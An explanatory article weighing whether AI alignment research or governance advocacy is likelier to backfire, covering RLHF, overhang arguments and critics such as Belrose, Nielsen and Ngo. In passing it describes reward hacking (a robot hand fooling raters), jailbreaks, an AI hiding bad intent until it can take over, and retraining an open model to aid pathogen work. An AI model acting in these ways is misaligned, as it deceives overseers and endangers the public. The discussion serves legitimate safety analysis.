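# Could AI safety work make things worse? Technical alignment research and governance advocacy compared

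## What it means for safety work to backfire

AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, including catastrophes on the scale of a pandemic or a nuclear war. People in the field worry about accidents, in which an AI system acts in a way nobody intended, and about misuse, in which someone uses a system to do harm, such as by making a biological weapon. Most either do technical research on AI systems or try to change the rules under which companies build and sell them. Both kinds of work could leave the world worse off. A research result might help a company release a dangerous product sooner, and a campaign for regulation might lead to a bad law.

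### The two kinds of work

Technical alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what their developers or users intend, and how to check that they do. This definition doesn't require those intentions to be good. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) also includes work that doesn't improve any system's behavior but might keep a badly behaved system from reaching the public, such as testing for dangerous abilities.

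*AI safety technical research*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, places technical safety jobs on a spectrum from experiments on existing models to mathematics about future ones. An engineer at an AI company, or at a nonprofit evaluator such as METR, writes and runs tests of whether a new model can do something dangerous. An interpretability researcher studies a model's inner workings and tries to explain in human terms why it produces its outputs. A theorist may spend most of the week trying to prove theorems about the properties a safe learning algorithm should have.

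Governance advocacy means efforts to persuade governments, companies or the public to adopt rules or limits on AI, including calls for a pause. *How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination* lists advocacy and lobbying alongside five other kinds of governance work, including policy research and outside auditing.

One example is ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). In April 2026 it advertised for an advocate in Washington to focus on Republican members of Congress and the national security community. A typical day might start with emails to dozens of legislative staffers, according to the advertisement, *(Senior) Policy Advisor* (ControlAI, 2026). The group has one staff member in Canada and one in Germany, who brief lawmakers on the danger. Across all countries it had briefed 279 lawmakers by March 2026, according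 to Andrea (2026), in *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*. Other people do similar work inside government. A staffer on a congressional committee can persuade a member to take up a proposal and then help write the bill. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* says this sort of implementation is often a bigger bottleneck than a shortage of good ideas.

### How RLHF works

Many arguments about the side effects of technical research concern one method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model toward answers that people rate highly. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out behaviour, receives a numerical score (the reward), and shifts toward whatever scored well. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write the scoring rule. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave the example of a robot that scrambles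 an egg. A simple rule for that task will often reward behaviour that satisfies the rule but isn't what the person wanted. The paper linked this difficulty to concerns about AI systems whose objectives differ from human values, and proposed learning the rule from people's judgments. People watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

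In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the method to GPT-3, an OpenAI language model trained to predict the next word of internet text. About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to roughly 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate those answers.

The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example of one pair, in which two models were asked who the president of South Africa is. One answered "Jacob Zuma", a former president. The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change, and the person judging preferred that answer. Picking the better of two answers is usually easier than writing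 an ideal one, which *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) counts among the method's advantages.

Next, a separate model learns to predict these choices. This reward model takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out one number, r. Training adjusts it until the gap between two answers' numbers fits the odds that a person prefers one to the other:

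probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. If A scores one point higher than B, the probability is 73%, and with a two-point lead it is 88%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten to every score doesn't change the probabilities. Once trained, the reward model can score any number of new answers without further human help.

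The last step trains the language model against the reward model. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. To keep the language model from drifting too far, the algorithm maximises the score minus a penalty:

score − β × log(probability of the answer now / probability of the answer at the start)

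β sets the weight of the penalty. If training has made an answer eight times as probable as it was at the start, the logarithm is about 2.1, and the algorithm subtracts 2.1 times β from the score.

The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates what people want. Reward hacking occurs when a system earns high scores without doing what people wanted, and Liu and colleagues mention repetitive and overlong answers as typical results. Casper and colleagues describe a robotic hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place itself between the object and the viewers, because the people judging flat images could not tell this from a real grasp. The result also depends on whose preferences the reward model learns. The contractors for GPT-3 agreed with one another in about 73% of comparisons, and Ouyang and colleagues describe the outcome as alignment to a specific group,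 mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than to human values in general.

Within those limits, RLHF worked well. The contractors preferred the answers of a small model trained with RLHF to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. They also found the trained models more truthful, though the models did worse on some standard language tests. OpenAI later used RLHF in ChatGPT, whose effect on the pace of AI is a separate dispute. Developers can now also replace the human judge with an AI or, in mathematics and programming, often with a program that checks whether an answer is right. Liu and colleagues see such checkers as a complement to RLHF, which they still consider necessary where quality is a matter of judgment.

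### What counts as a backfire

An effort to reduce AI risk backfires when it leaves that risk higher than it would have been without the effort. This follows an established use of the word in research on persuasion, where *Persuasive Backfiring* (Stibe, 2016) applies it to an intervention that helps to cause the behaviour it was meant to reduce, such as an anti-drug programme that leaves teenagers feeling that everyone else is trying drugs.

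The last part of this definition does most of the work. The counterfactual effect of an action is the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it. Suppose that a research group publishes a training method in January, that another group would have published the same method in July, and that companies go on to use it for twenty years. The counterfactual effect of the January paper is six months of earlier use, because companies would have had the method from July in any case. Blame shrinks along with credit here. If the method makes AI both safer and easier to sell, the first group brought both effects forward by six months and is responsible for the whole of neither. (Six months may still matter a good deal if other discoveries build on the method and also come sooner.)

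Guest and colleagues conclude that a public grant for alignment work of mainly commercial value may just replace work that AI companies would have paid for themselves, because the companies already have strong reasons to make their systems useful. Similarly, a campaign deserves little credit or blame for a law that the legislature was about to pass anyway.

People often compare projects with uncertain effects by their expected impact, which is the average of the possible effects, each weighted by its probability. A project that will probably help can still have a harmful expected impact. Suppose a project has a 60% chance of lowering the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point and a 40% chance of raising it by two. On average, it changes the risk by 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 2 = +0.2 points. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, a forum post, puts the chance that AI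 safety work has been net positive so far at "maybe 60%", as a loosely held guess. Even if that guess is right, the work's expected impact could have been harmful, because it also depends on the size of the possible benefits and harms.

Sign uncertainty means not knowing whether an action's net effect is good or bad. It differs from uncertainty about size, as when a doctor knows that a drug helps but not how much. In AI safety, even the sign of the expected impact can be in doubt. *Quotes*, a compilation of remarks from late 2025, opens with scepticism that anyone can weigh the good and bad effects precisely enough to call an effort positive or negative on average. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, has voiced a similar doubt about his own work.

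Complaints about safety work often treat different outcomes as the same. Some projects have no effect. A paper that no developer reads, or a briefing that changes no lawmaker's mind, uses money that could have funded a better project, but it doesn't make AI more dangerous.

Other projects have a harmful side effect but a larger benefit. Guest and colleagues describe four ways alignment work could increase risk, but still expect public support for it to be highly beneficial if funders take precautions. A critic who shows that a safety method also made AI more profitable has found a harmful side effect, but still has to show that it outweighs the benefit.

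Only net harm is a backfire in the full sense. One of the four problems on that list, the "dangerous valley", shows how this could happen even when the research succeeds. Suppose a company would earn 10 by releasing a system, but the release would cause expected damage of 200, of which the company would have to pay a tenth. It would lose 20 to gain 10, so it keeps the system in the laboratory. If safety research then cuts the expected damage to 80, the company's share falls to 8, and it releases the system. The research has made the system less dangerous, but it has also exposed the public to expected damage of 80 that it would not otherwise have faced.

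Finally, a project may harm only the reputation of the cause. A clumsy protest can make people dislike AI safety advocates without changing laws, companies or research budgets. This leaves the risk from AI unchanged, but the protest backfires if the lost goodwill later prevents a protective law from passing.

### Differential development

Researchers have justified much technical work as differential development, which means advancing protective technology faster than the dangerous technology it protects against. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea in 2002 as "differential technological development", in a passage that *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) reprints and criticises. Bostrom argued that a ban on a technology with large commercial potential will probably fail, and that for some technologies a single breach could be fatal. He thought people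 could still influence how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. In biology, for instance, he recommended promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, and delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

For AI, the protective technology is alignment together with other safeguards, and the dangerous technology is greater capability, meaning the range of tasks a system can do and how well it does them. Guest and colleagues want progress on safeguards to be high relative to progress on capabilities. This standard tolerates some capability spillover, the part of a safety result that also makes AI more powerful, useful or profitable. A result that brings safeguards forward by a year and dangerous capabilities by a month does well. If those figures were swapped, it would do badly, even though it still advanced safety. How much spillover a given piece of work produces is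 a factual question.

Bostrom's definition also included slowing the dangerous technology down, which is what advocates of a pause or ban try to do, but he had little faith in bans. Nielsen finds him too dismissive, and compares bans to the locks on a house, which are worth having even though they will not stop a determined burglar.

A harder problem is deciding which technologies are protective. Many analysts of the American "Star Wars" programme, a shield against nuclear missiles, thought that it would make the United States more likely to strike first, since the country would have less to fear from retaliation. Bostrom's 2002 paper listed superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting because it could help to control dangerous nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would now classify it that way, and recommends that independent evaluators regularly re-examine any claim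 that a line of work is protective.

People in the field suspect that safety work could raise the risk by the following routes.

| Side | Suspected route | How it would raise the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical alignment research | Capability spillover | A safety result also makes AI more powerful, useful or profitable, and so speeds up development. |
| | Dangerous valley | A system becomes safe enough for a company to release while it is still too dangerous for the public. |
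| | False sense of security | Partial success leads companies or governments to drop other precautions. |
| | Crowding out | A method that will fail draws effort away from one that would have worked. |
| | Bad principal | A system that reliably follows orders helps a criminal or a tyrant who controls it. |
| Governance advocacy | Racing | Warnings about the power of AI lead companies or governments to hurry to build it first. |
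| | Displacement | Development that a rule stops in one place reappears in another place or company. |
| | Overhang | Unused room for quick progress builds up during a pause, and developers later use it all at once. |
| | Regulatory capture | Regulation bends to serve the AI industry instead of the public. |
| | Partisan coding | People associate AI safety with one political party and take sides by party loyalty. |
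| | Misdirected rules | A law misses the main danger and leaves the impression that the government has dealt with it. |
| | Concentration of power | Rules leave very powerful AI in the hands of a few companies or officials. |

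## The view that advocacy is the riskier side

Many critics of governance advocacy share the advocates' fear of advanced AI but argue that a campaign aimed at governments can do far more damage than a research paper. A mistake in a national law affects the whole industry at once. Advocates also don't control the final text, because legislators, officials and lobbyists shape it, and most of them have other aims. No one can test a moratorium on a small scale either, since one that covered only a few developers would have different effects.

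Research looks safer than advocacy. Researchers tried RLHF on simulated robots years before any popular product used it. Most papers change what developers do only slightly, and other researchers can learn something even from a failed experiment. Critics conclude that advocates need stronger evidence than researchers do before they act. Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, puts the burden of proof on those who want a moratorium, because governments don't pause most new technologies.

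### What governments do with a warning

*AI Regulation is Unsafe* (Tabarrok, 2024) argues that advocacy is risky mainly because it has to work through governments. Most of the harm from a global catastrophe would fall on foreigners and future generations, so an elected government has little incentive to prevent it, but strong incentives to build weapons and protect well-organised groups at home. Tabarrok cites nuclear technology as a precedent, since governments regulated civilian nuclear power strictly while racing one another to build bombs. They might treat AI the same way.

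Even a very successful campaign may have this problem. The American environmental movement of the 1970s won the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes federal agencies study a project's environmental effects before approving it. Tabarrok argues that the law now hinders clean energy, because oil and gas projects have exemptions that wind and solar farms lack. Lawmakers can also misunderstand warnings about AI. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that superhuman machine intelligence threatened humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs.

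One disappointing law can't show how often this happens. The United States also passed the Clean Air Act and banned leaded petrol, and critics of the essay have asked why the disappointing law should be a better guide than these. Tabarrok also defends private companies by arguing that they often look further ahead than politicians do, as when a retiring farmer avoids exhausting the soil because the farm would then sell for less. But that incentive depends on the farmer owning the soil. A company that would pay for only a tenth of the damage from its product, as in the earlier example of the dangerous valley, has much less reason to prevent that damage.

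### Belrose's case against a pause

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, wrote an essay for an online debate in September 2023, when GPT-4 was the strongest model available to the public. She argued that pausing AI development would make alignment research worse, cause a sudden jump in AI's abilities when the pause ended, and push development underground or abroad.

She first argues that alignment depends on trial and error. Researchers build a system, see how it misbehaves, correct it and try again. A pause would confine them to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align fairly well. She cites the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when researchers had no general-purpose system to experiment on. They worked on theory, argued about philosophy and ran occasional toy experiments. She thinks this work helped very little and may have done net harm by spreading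 misleading ideas about how AI systems would behave.

That comparison is weaker than it looks, because researchers before 2020 had no capable language models, whereas during a pause they would still have every model that existed when it began. If a pause began today, that would include systems far stronger than GPT-4. Belrose is still right that a pause would rule out tests on the next generation of models, and some failures may appear only in those models.

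She also believes that alignment and capabilities are almost inseparable, so halting one would hamper the other. If she is right, alignment research must routinely make AI more capable, which undercuts the idea that it is the cautious option.

The rest of her case turns on the difference between an ideal pause and a realistic one. An ideal pause would bind every government that could develop powerful AI, and would end gradually. Belrose expects a real one to cover a few Western countries and to leave out research on computer chips. She predicts that:

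- illegal laboratories would rent computers abroad, and the least cautious researchers would take jobs with foreign companies;
- legal laboratories would design models that fall just outside the law's definition of a "frontier" model;
- safety researchers would need official permission for work that might also improve capabilities;
- countries outside the pause would start to catch up, and political pressure would then end it abruptly.

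Some critics answered that a national pause could serve as a stop-gap until governments agreed on something stronger. Belrose replied that a pause might not lead to a global agreement, and that people should ask whether it would do harm without one. In a later note she opposed even a global pause, arguing that the institutions needed to enforce it would create too great a risk of permanent worldwide tyranny. Evidence that a treaty is achievable would therefore not be enough to change her mind.

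### The overhang argument

Belrose's fear of a sudden jump rests on the overhang argument. Opponents of a pause use this argument to argue that delay is dangerous, and some alignment researchers have used it to defend work that speeds AI up.

AI progress depends on inputs including chips, money, algorithms and skilled people. If something holds back one input while the others keep growing, unused potential builds up, and developers can exploit it all at once when the restraint ends. Gradual progress gives people time to find and fix each system's faults before a stronger one arrives. After a sudden jump, they may face a much stronger system with no experience of anything close to it.

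Belrose puts numbers on the build-up. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a given sum could buy in graphics chips doubled about every 2.5 years. At that rate, the improvement over a pause of t years is

2^(t / 2.5)

Ten years contain four doublings, which makes chips 16 times better for the money. Twenty years contain eight, for a factor of 256. If a law halted the training of stronger models but left chip development alone, developers could use the whole improvement on the day the law lapsed. The same formula gives a factor of only about 1.3 for a one-year pause and 1.15 for six months, so her figures count mainly against long pauses. (They leave out any money or new algorithms that developers might save up in the meantime.)

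The other use of the argument appears in *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026), which quotes two passages by Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences. Christiano thought that weak investment in agents, programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks, would leave "dry tinder". Once the incentives grew, investment would rise sharply and developers would make all the easy improvements quickly. Earlier investment would use up those improvements and slow later progress. He defended RLHF in a similar way, arguing that without it people would underestimate AI for longer and then catch up more abruptly.

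Christiano also gave rough figures for agents. He guessed that speeding up progress by one day now would slow later progress by half a day, though he found anything from zero to 0.9 days reasonable. On his central guess, powerful AI would still arrive half a day sooner, so the trade could be worthwhile only if days closer to its arrival are more valuable. They might be, because researchers could then study dangerous systems directly and governments would be more attentive. For technical work, he guessed that a late day was worth about two early ones, and often more. At two, the trade breaks even. If later progress slowed by only a fifth of a day, a late day would have to be worth five early ones to break even. Christiano was ambivalent about faster progress on agents and advised against pursuing it as a way to improve safety.

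Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, replies that the supposed later bottleneck is always whatever nobody has yet sped up. He calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps". He says people in AI safety defended faster work on algorithms, more investment and wider public understanding of AI, each time assuming that something else would hold progress back. Others worked on getting American visas for AI researchers, or considered starting a Europe-wide AI project. The overhang argument requires some input to stay scarce after the others have grown, but no input will be left to slow AI down later if somebody has a reason to accelerate each one.

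Christiano's own accounting has the same limit. He noted that speeding up everything by one day brings powerful AI exactly one day closer, with no later slowdown to offset it. Early work on a neglected input can slow later progress, but only while other inputs stay scarce.

Chips were the best candidate for a lasting bottleneck, because expanding their supply is slow and expensive. Ngo thinks this defence now looks weak, since AI's success has attracted so much capital. AI investment accounted for 39% of real growth in the American economy in the first nine months of 2025. Several safety researchers, including Christiano, also take seriously a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own software so fast that progress no longer depends on getting more chips. If that happens, a chip shortage won't slow the dangerous stage, and people who sped up software to avoid a hardware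 overhang will have brought the danger closer. Ngo doesn't expect a software-only singularity, but he argues that taking it seriously is inconsistent with relying on chips as a lasting bottleneck.

As an example, Ngo recalls hearing Altman argue in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress on algorithms would reduce a potential overhang of computing power. Ngo later learned that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would have made any such overhang larger.

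Some readers who disagreed with much of Ngo's essay accepted this part. Sam Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, commented that the overhang arguments seem "bad or half-baked in retrospect". Another commenter, who had once found them extremely convincing, now doubted that delaying language models by four years would have made later progress much faster.

Ngo's reply weakens the excuse for acceleration more than it weakens the case against a pause. Belrose's argument doesn't depend on a natural bottleneck, because the law would hold training back while chips improved. But if demand for AI now pays for much of the progress in chips, a pause would slow that progress too, and ten years would yield less than a factor of 16. A pause would also delay dangerous systems, even if it ended abruptly. It would backfire only if the sudden catch-up did more harm than the delay did good. Belrose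 thinks it probably would backfire, but she doesn't estimate the harm or the benefit.

Another objection to early pauses does not depend on an overhang. Carl Shulman, a researcher quoted by Ngo, argues that the willingness to pause is limited and will do more good later, when the systems are more dangerous. An early pause, especially a voluntary one, could use it up. Ngo is sceptical of this argument too.

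### Rules passed for the wrong reasons

The 2023 forum post *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* criticizes advocates who keep quiet about extinction and campaign on more familiar dangers, hoping to slow AI down or win influence for later. Its author wants strong regulation and thinks governments should stop anyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to align it.

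In the post's scenario, lawmakers require companies to stop "jailbreaks" (tricks that make a model ignore its safety training) and to keep models from helping with biological weapons. OpenAI spends $2 billion on preventing jailbreaks, and Anthropic sells a service that removes dangerous biology from training data. Both companies have met the legal requirements, so they keep building stronger systems until one escapes control.

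The advocates would then need a much stricter law, and their earlier success would make it harder to pass. Lawmakers would have to reopen a settled question, accept that there was a different, larger danger, and trust people who had concealed their main concern. Many lawmakers would have backed the first law because they believed the country could enjoy AI's benefits once companies had fixed the stated problems. Having fixed those problems, the companies would oppose further limits.

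The post gives two lesser reasons for concern. Governments may hear that a technology is dangerous and race to acquire it, and advocates who make claims outside their expertise may lose the trust of technical experts. One group, for instance, predicted on its web page that criminals would probably use AI to hack almost everything and shut down the internet. The group changed the page after the author objected.

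The author later added two notes to the post, the first reporting somewhat changed views. In a comment written after talks with policy professionals, the author allowed that raising less extreme risks might be a fair way to get a meeting, provided the advocate then raised extinction too. The talks also strengthened the author's more practical worry that newcomers who approach lawmakers without experienced help can spoil other people's efforts. In the second note, the author writes, without giving reasons, that their views have changed further and that the post no longer fully represents them.

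A weak law could plausibly block a stronger one, but the post doesn't name a case where this happened. A commenter argued the opposite, that early work on modest rules gives advocates the contacts and experience they need to win better ones. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations*, written by someone who wants an international ban on superintelligence, considers both how weak rules might reduce the risk of extinction and what their downsides might be.

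### How advocates reply

Recruiting sponsors from both parties for every bill deals with partisanship, but a law that both parties support can still serve the companies it regulates or miss the main danger. Some advocates who accept that a campaign tied to one party can backfire think bipartisan advocacy carries little risk.

Their broader reply is that inaction can also do harm. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, answered Tabarrok that regulation often goes wrong but that a world without it is in even greater danger. He compared it to surgery on a patient who will probably die without treatment. In the same 2024 discussion, Ngo quoted the opposite advice, that people who think everything is doomed should try not to make a mess, because their best hope is that they are mistaken. He thought that rules strict enough to satisfy the most worried people had a significant chance of causing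 a catastrophe, through totalitarian government or officials who were worse at alignment than companies.

Kokotajlo agreed with more of this than his first answer suggests. He had come to see regulatory capture as the most likely outcome, and he opposed generic calls for more regulation. He wanted narrower rules, such as requiring companies to tell the public what their internal systems can do and to publish why they think those systems are safe.

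*For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (Salib, 2025) describes writers who favour targeted rules against AI catastrophes in principle but oppose such a bill when one appears. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues against the belief that a country can make itself safe by removing oversight and winning the AI race.

However, a flawed law might prevent a better one from passing later. Suppose a weak law lowers the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point but also cuts the chance of a later strong law from 30% to 15%. If the strong law would have lowered the risk by ten points, its reduced chance of passing adds 1.5 points of expected risk, which outweighs the weak law's one-point benefit. If the weak law cut the strong law's chances by less than ten percentage points, passing it would be the better choice. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction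 Risk* argues that advocates should look for such effects, and compares proposing a policy without doing so to propaganda.

### Which premises are factual

Evidence could support or undermine much of the case against advocacy, including the claims about racing, displacement, regulatory capture and partisan coding. It could also show how fast chips would improve without demand from AI companies, and how often legislatures strengthen a weak first law.

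Other premises cannot be checked against records because they are forecasts, such as how likely a future enforcement agency is to become tyrannical, or moral judgments, such as how much risk of tyranny people should accept to avoid extinction.

An exchange between Kokotajlo and the writer Matthew Barnett, also in reply to Tabarrok, shows how much depends on such forecasts. Barnett gives great weight to people alive today, about 0.7% of whom die each year. If advanced AI would soon prevent most of those deaths, a one-year pause would have to lower the chance that AI kills everyone by at least 0.7 percentage points to benefit them overall. Kokotajlo thought a year's pause at the right moment would improve the odds of a good outcome by ten points or more. Barnett put the total risk at not much more than 10%, so a gain that large would require removing nearly all of it. He found it plausible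 that a pause could lower the risk by 0.7 points, but doubted the explanations people had given of how it would make AI safer.

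## The view that technical alignment research is the riskier side

Belrose opposed a pause partly because alignment and capabilities are hard to separate. Other writers conclude from the same observation that alignment research is riskier than governance advocacy. A legislature can reject a bad bill, but a training method that makes AI both safer and easier to sell spreads without anyone's approval.

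Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, argues that alignment work speeds up the development of AI systems that will be dangerous even when they work as intended. Richard Ngo argues that researchers who meant to favour safety over capability ended up favouring capability over safety, and that their colleagues let it happen.

### Safety that the market already pays for

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, called practical alignment work "extremely accelerationist". He compared ChatGPT with Microsoft's earlier chatbot Tay, which users could easily push into doing terrible things. He thought that if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, AI would still be getting minor mentions on newspapers' inside pages. Methods such as RLHF made models acceptable to customers, investors and governments, though researchers dispute how much this sped AI up.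 Nielsen was "genuinely torn" about what to do, because people learn fastest by working on real systems.

Two years later, Nielsen had made up his mind. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) describes alignment as "market-supplied safety". Companies pay for it because a model that insults customers or ignores instructions sells badly. They have much less reason to pay for safety outside their own products, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA or building institutions to govern new technology. On this view, someone who wants to reduce risk should work on what the market neglects.

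Nielsen also argues that obedient AI is dangerous. Suppose a member of a doomsday cult asks a superintelligence for a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola. One such cult, Japan's Aum Shinrikyo, had over 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s and ran chemical and biological weapons programmes. A well-aligned system would refuse, but Nielsen doesn't expect every system to, because armies, criminals and open-source groups will adapt the same methods to their own ideas of what an AI should do. He cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, who spent a few hundred dollars to retrain an openly available model so that it gave far more help with making pandemic agents. That result applies to models anyone can download. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can protect the safeguards better, at least until others learn to build an equally capable one.

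This view rests on Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that some undiscovered technology would devastate civilisation once people found it. Nielsen worries most about a cheap and easy version, a "recipe for ruin". He thinks one probably exists but can't prove it. If he is right, superintelligence would help people find it much sooner, and keeping the machine under control would make little difference. He compares the problem to fire safety, which depends on buildings and fire services because nobody can make a safe match.

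Nielsen concludes that many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction, or something about as bad, more likely, though he desperately hopes he is wrong. He suggests that researchers ask whether their work makes AI companies more powerful or builds capacity elsewhere in society. He favours work on governance, defensive technology, and a pause or slowdown.

The claim that companies would have paid for alignment work anyway weakens the claim that the work does net harm. If they would have paid for it, the work has little counterfactual effect, good or bad, so it may waste talent but doesn't make things worse. The charge of net harm fits people who developed a method before there was commercial demand for it, as the inventors of RLHF arguably did.

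Nielsen also says much less about how governance could go wrong. In 2023 he wrote that keeping every superintelligent system safe seemed to require all-seeing surveillance, which he called a fraught path. Belrose's fear of tyranny applies here too.

### The random-bomb analogy

In the 2023 notes, Nielsen compares alignment techniques to the systems that control when a nuclear bomb goes off. If bombs exploded at random, nobody would think them worth building, and there would be no nuclear threat.

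The analogy works only if an unreliable AI is as useless to its builder as an unreliable bomb. A bomb that explodes at the wrong moment may kill its owner, but a language model that sometimes lies can still write useful software. In the discussion of *What just happened?*, Sam Marks of Anthropic argued similarly that very smart models are valuable even when they are poorly aligned, and that companies compete mainly on intelligence. Microsoft released its Bing chatbot even though it gave fairly unhinged answers and, according to Ngo, had no RLHF training.

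People would also quickly notice bombs that exploded at random, so Nielsen's analogy suits faults that customers can see, such as rudeness or a failure to follow instructions, but not hidden ones. An AI system might behave well while it was weak and turn against its developers only once it could win. The developers would see no reason to stop building it, so leaving that fault unfixed would protect nobody.

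### If disobedient AI is the main danger

Nielsen accepts that an AI could escape human control, though some readers took him to deny it. He thinks control is a secondary question because so much destructive power would be dangerous in anyone's hands. But whether alignment research backfires depends heavily on how these two dangers compare.

Suppose the total danger is 100 units, of which 80 come from disobedient AI and 20 from people misusing obedient AI. Research that cuts the danger of disobedience by a tenth leaves 92 units. Faster AI progress would cancel the gain if it raised the remaining danger by about 9%. If only 20 of the 100 units came from disobedience, the same research would leave 98 units, and a rise of about 2% would cancel the gain.

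So Nielsen's argument can still hold if disobedience is the main danger, but only with much more acceleration. He could reply that cutting disobedience by a tenth is optimistic, because one company's alignment method doesn't protect anyone from a rival that uses a worse method or none.

Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and colleague of Nielsen's, raised the case in which alignment would matter most, where a single AI (a "singleton") ends up in charge of everything and its goals determine the outcome. Nielsen answered that alignment would still be only one part of safety, and one likely to be well supplied. He thought the focus on alignment had probably brought a singleton closer but also made one less likely to arise at all. He called the issue "genuinely very complicated".

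A weak point in this argument is the claim that alignment is well supplied. Companies earn money by fixing faults that customers notice, and have less reason to fix one that would appear only when a future system tried to seize power. A commenter on *What just happened?* distinguished between "legible" problems, which companies will eventually fix anyway, and "illegible" ones, which they won't. If that is right, Nielsen's argument is strong against research that improves today's products but much weaker against work on faults that nobody can yet see or sell a fix for.

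### Ngo on motives and accountability

Ngo's 2026 series of essays is mostly a history. Alignment researchers planned to pursue differential development, but in his view they did the opposite, advancing capabilities more effectively than anyone else while making little progress on alignment. He calls this tendency to produce the opposite of one's stated goals "pessimization".

His explanation begins with individuals, who justified their work by its counterfactual effect. Nobody can observe what would have happened without a project, and many guesses are plausible, so a person who wants a job, money or influence can easily settle on one that makes the project look helpful.

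*What just happened?* gives examples from three companies. At OpenAI in 2021, John Schulman was working on WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. Ngo remembers him arguing that models that could look things up would be more honest, which was apparently enough to bring several safety-minded researchers onto the project. WebGPT was the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. At DeepMind, Geoffrey Irving, who had come from OpenAI, helped start the company's first large language model in 2020 and then led work on a chatbot trained with RLHF. People there argued that language models were a safer route to advanced AI than DeepMind's usual reinforcement learning. Ngo doubts that they meant it, since researchers worried about reinforcement learning should have been reluctant to pioneer RLHF. Anthropic's first paper presented building a general-purpose assistant as a way to "tackle alignment directly".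 Ngo objects that its researchers were inventing the assistant to have something to align.

Colleagues who might have challenged such reasoning seldom did so in public. Ngo blames a fear of criticising powerful people and a habit of assuming good faith. He found no public criticism of OpenAI that Christiano made while working there. Ngo also says he once voted down a post about the field's silence on AI companies, probably because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. A commenter who joined DeepMind's communications and policy staff in 2018 described similar pressure. The commenter said the company guided researchers to dismiss questions about existential risk as science-fiction alarmism, and that changing this took months of internal persuasion.

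Ngo compares arguments about marginal benefit to the pitch of an investor who says the market is a bubble but promises to sell before it bursts. He wants researchers to choose as though they were deciding for many people in similar positions, and to say publicly which beliefs a decision rests on. If Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had publicly declared an intention not to advance capabilities, employees and outsiders could have responded when the company started advancing them.

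Ngo is confident that people who tend to achieve the opposite of their goals shouldn't hold great power, but he isn't confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world, because judging that would take the kind of large-scale reckoning he distrusts. He considers most governance work even more likely to backfire, because politics is so adversarial. He admires the courage of people who campaign for a pause, but thinks they can't reliably tell which strategies lead toward dictatorial power. He also thinks one of the field's current mistakes is urging the US government to take advanced AI much more seriously.

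### Replies to Ngo

One reply is that capabilities were easier to advance than alignment, especially while AI systems were weak, and that any warning that AI will be important leads some people to race to build it. If so, the poor record doesn't prove that anyone chose badly or acted dishonestly, because there may have been no option that improved safety more relative to capabilities.

To answer this, Ngo needs to show that the reasoning was bad at the time, and his evidence for that is mixed. He is more reliable on what people built than on their motives. A commenter pointed out that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a severe critic of mainstream alignment research, had praised one of OpenAI's early RLHF papers. Ngo said this moved him a little toward thinking the work had been a reasonable bet that looks bad only in hindsight. He also withdrew a claim that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back an influential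 paper on how models improve with scale, after readers produced evidence of a delay of about six months.

Another commenter asked Ngo to weigh the harm from acceleration against the benefits. He said he couldn't show that the harm was greater, because the defence relied on counterfactuals that are too hard to evaluate. He proposed that the community treat arguments of this kind as rationalisation by default, unless the person making them has shown integrity, for instance by criticising an employer. The commenter thought this would rule out too many good strategies. The same rule would also count against advocates, because their case for a pause depends just as much on what would happen without one.

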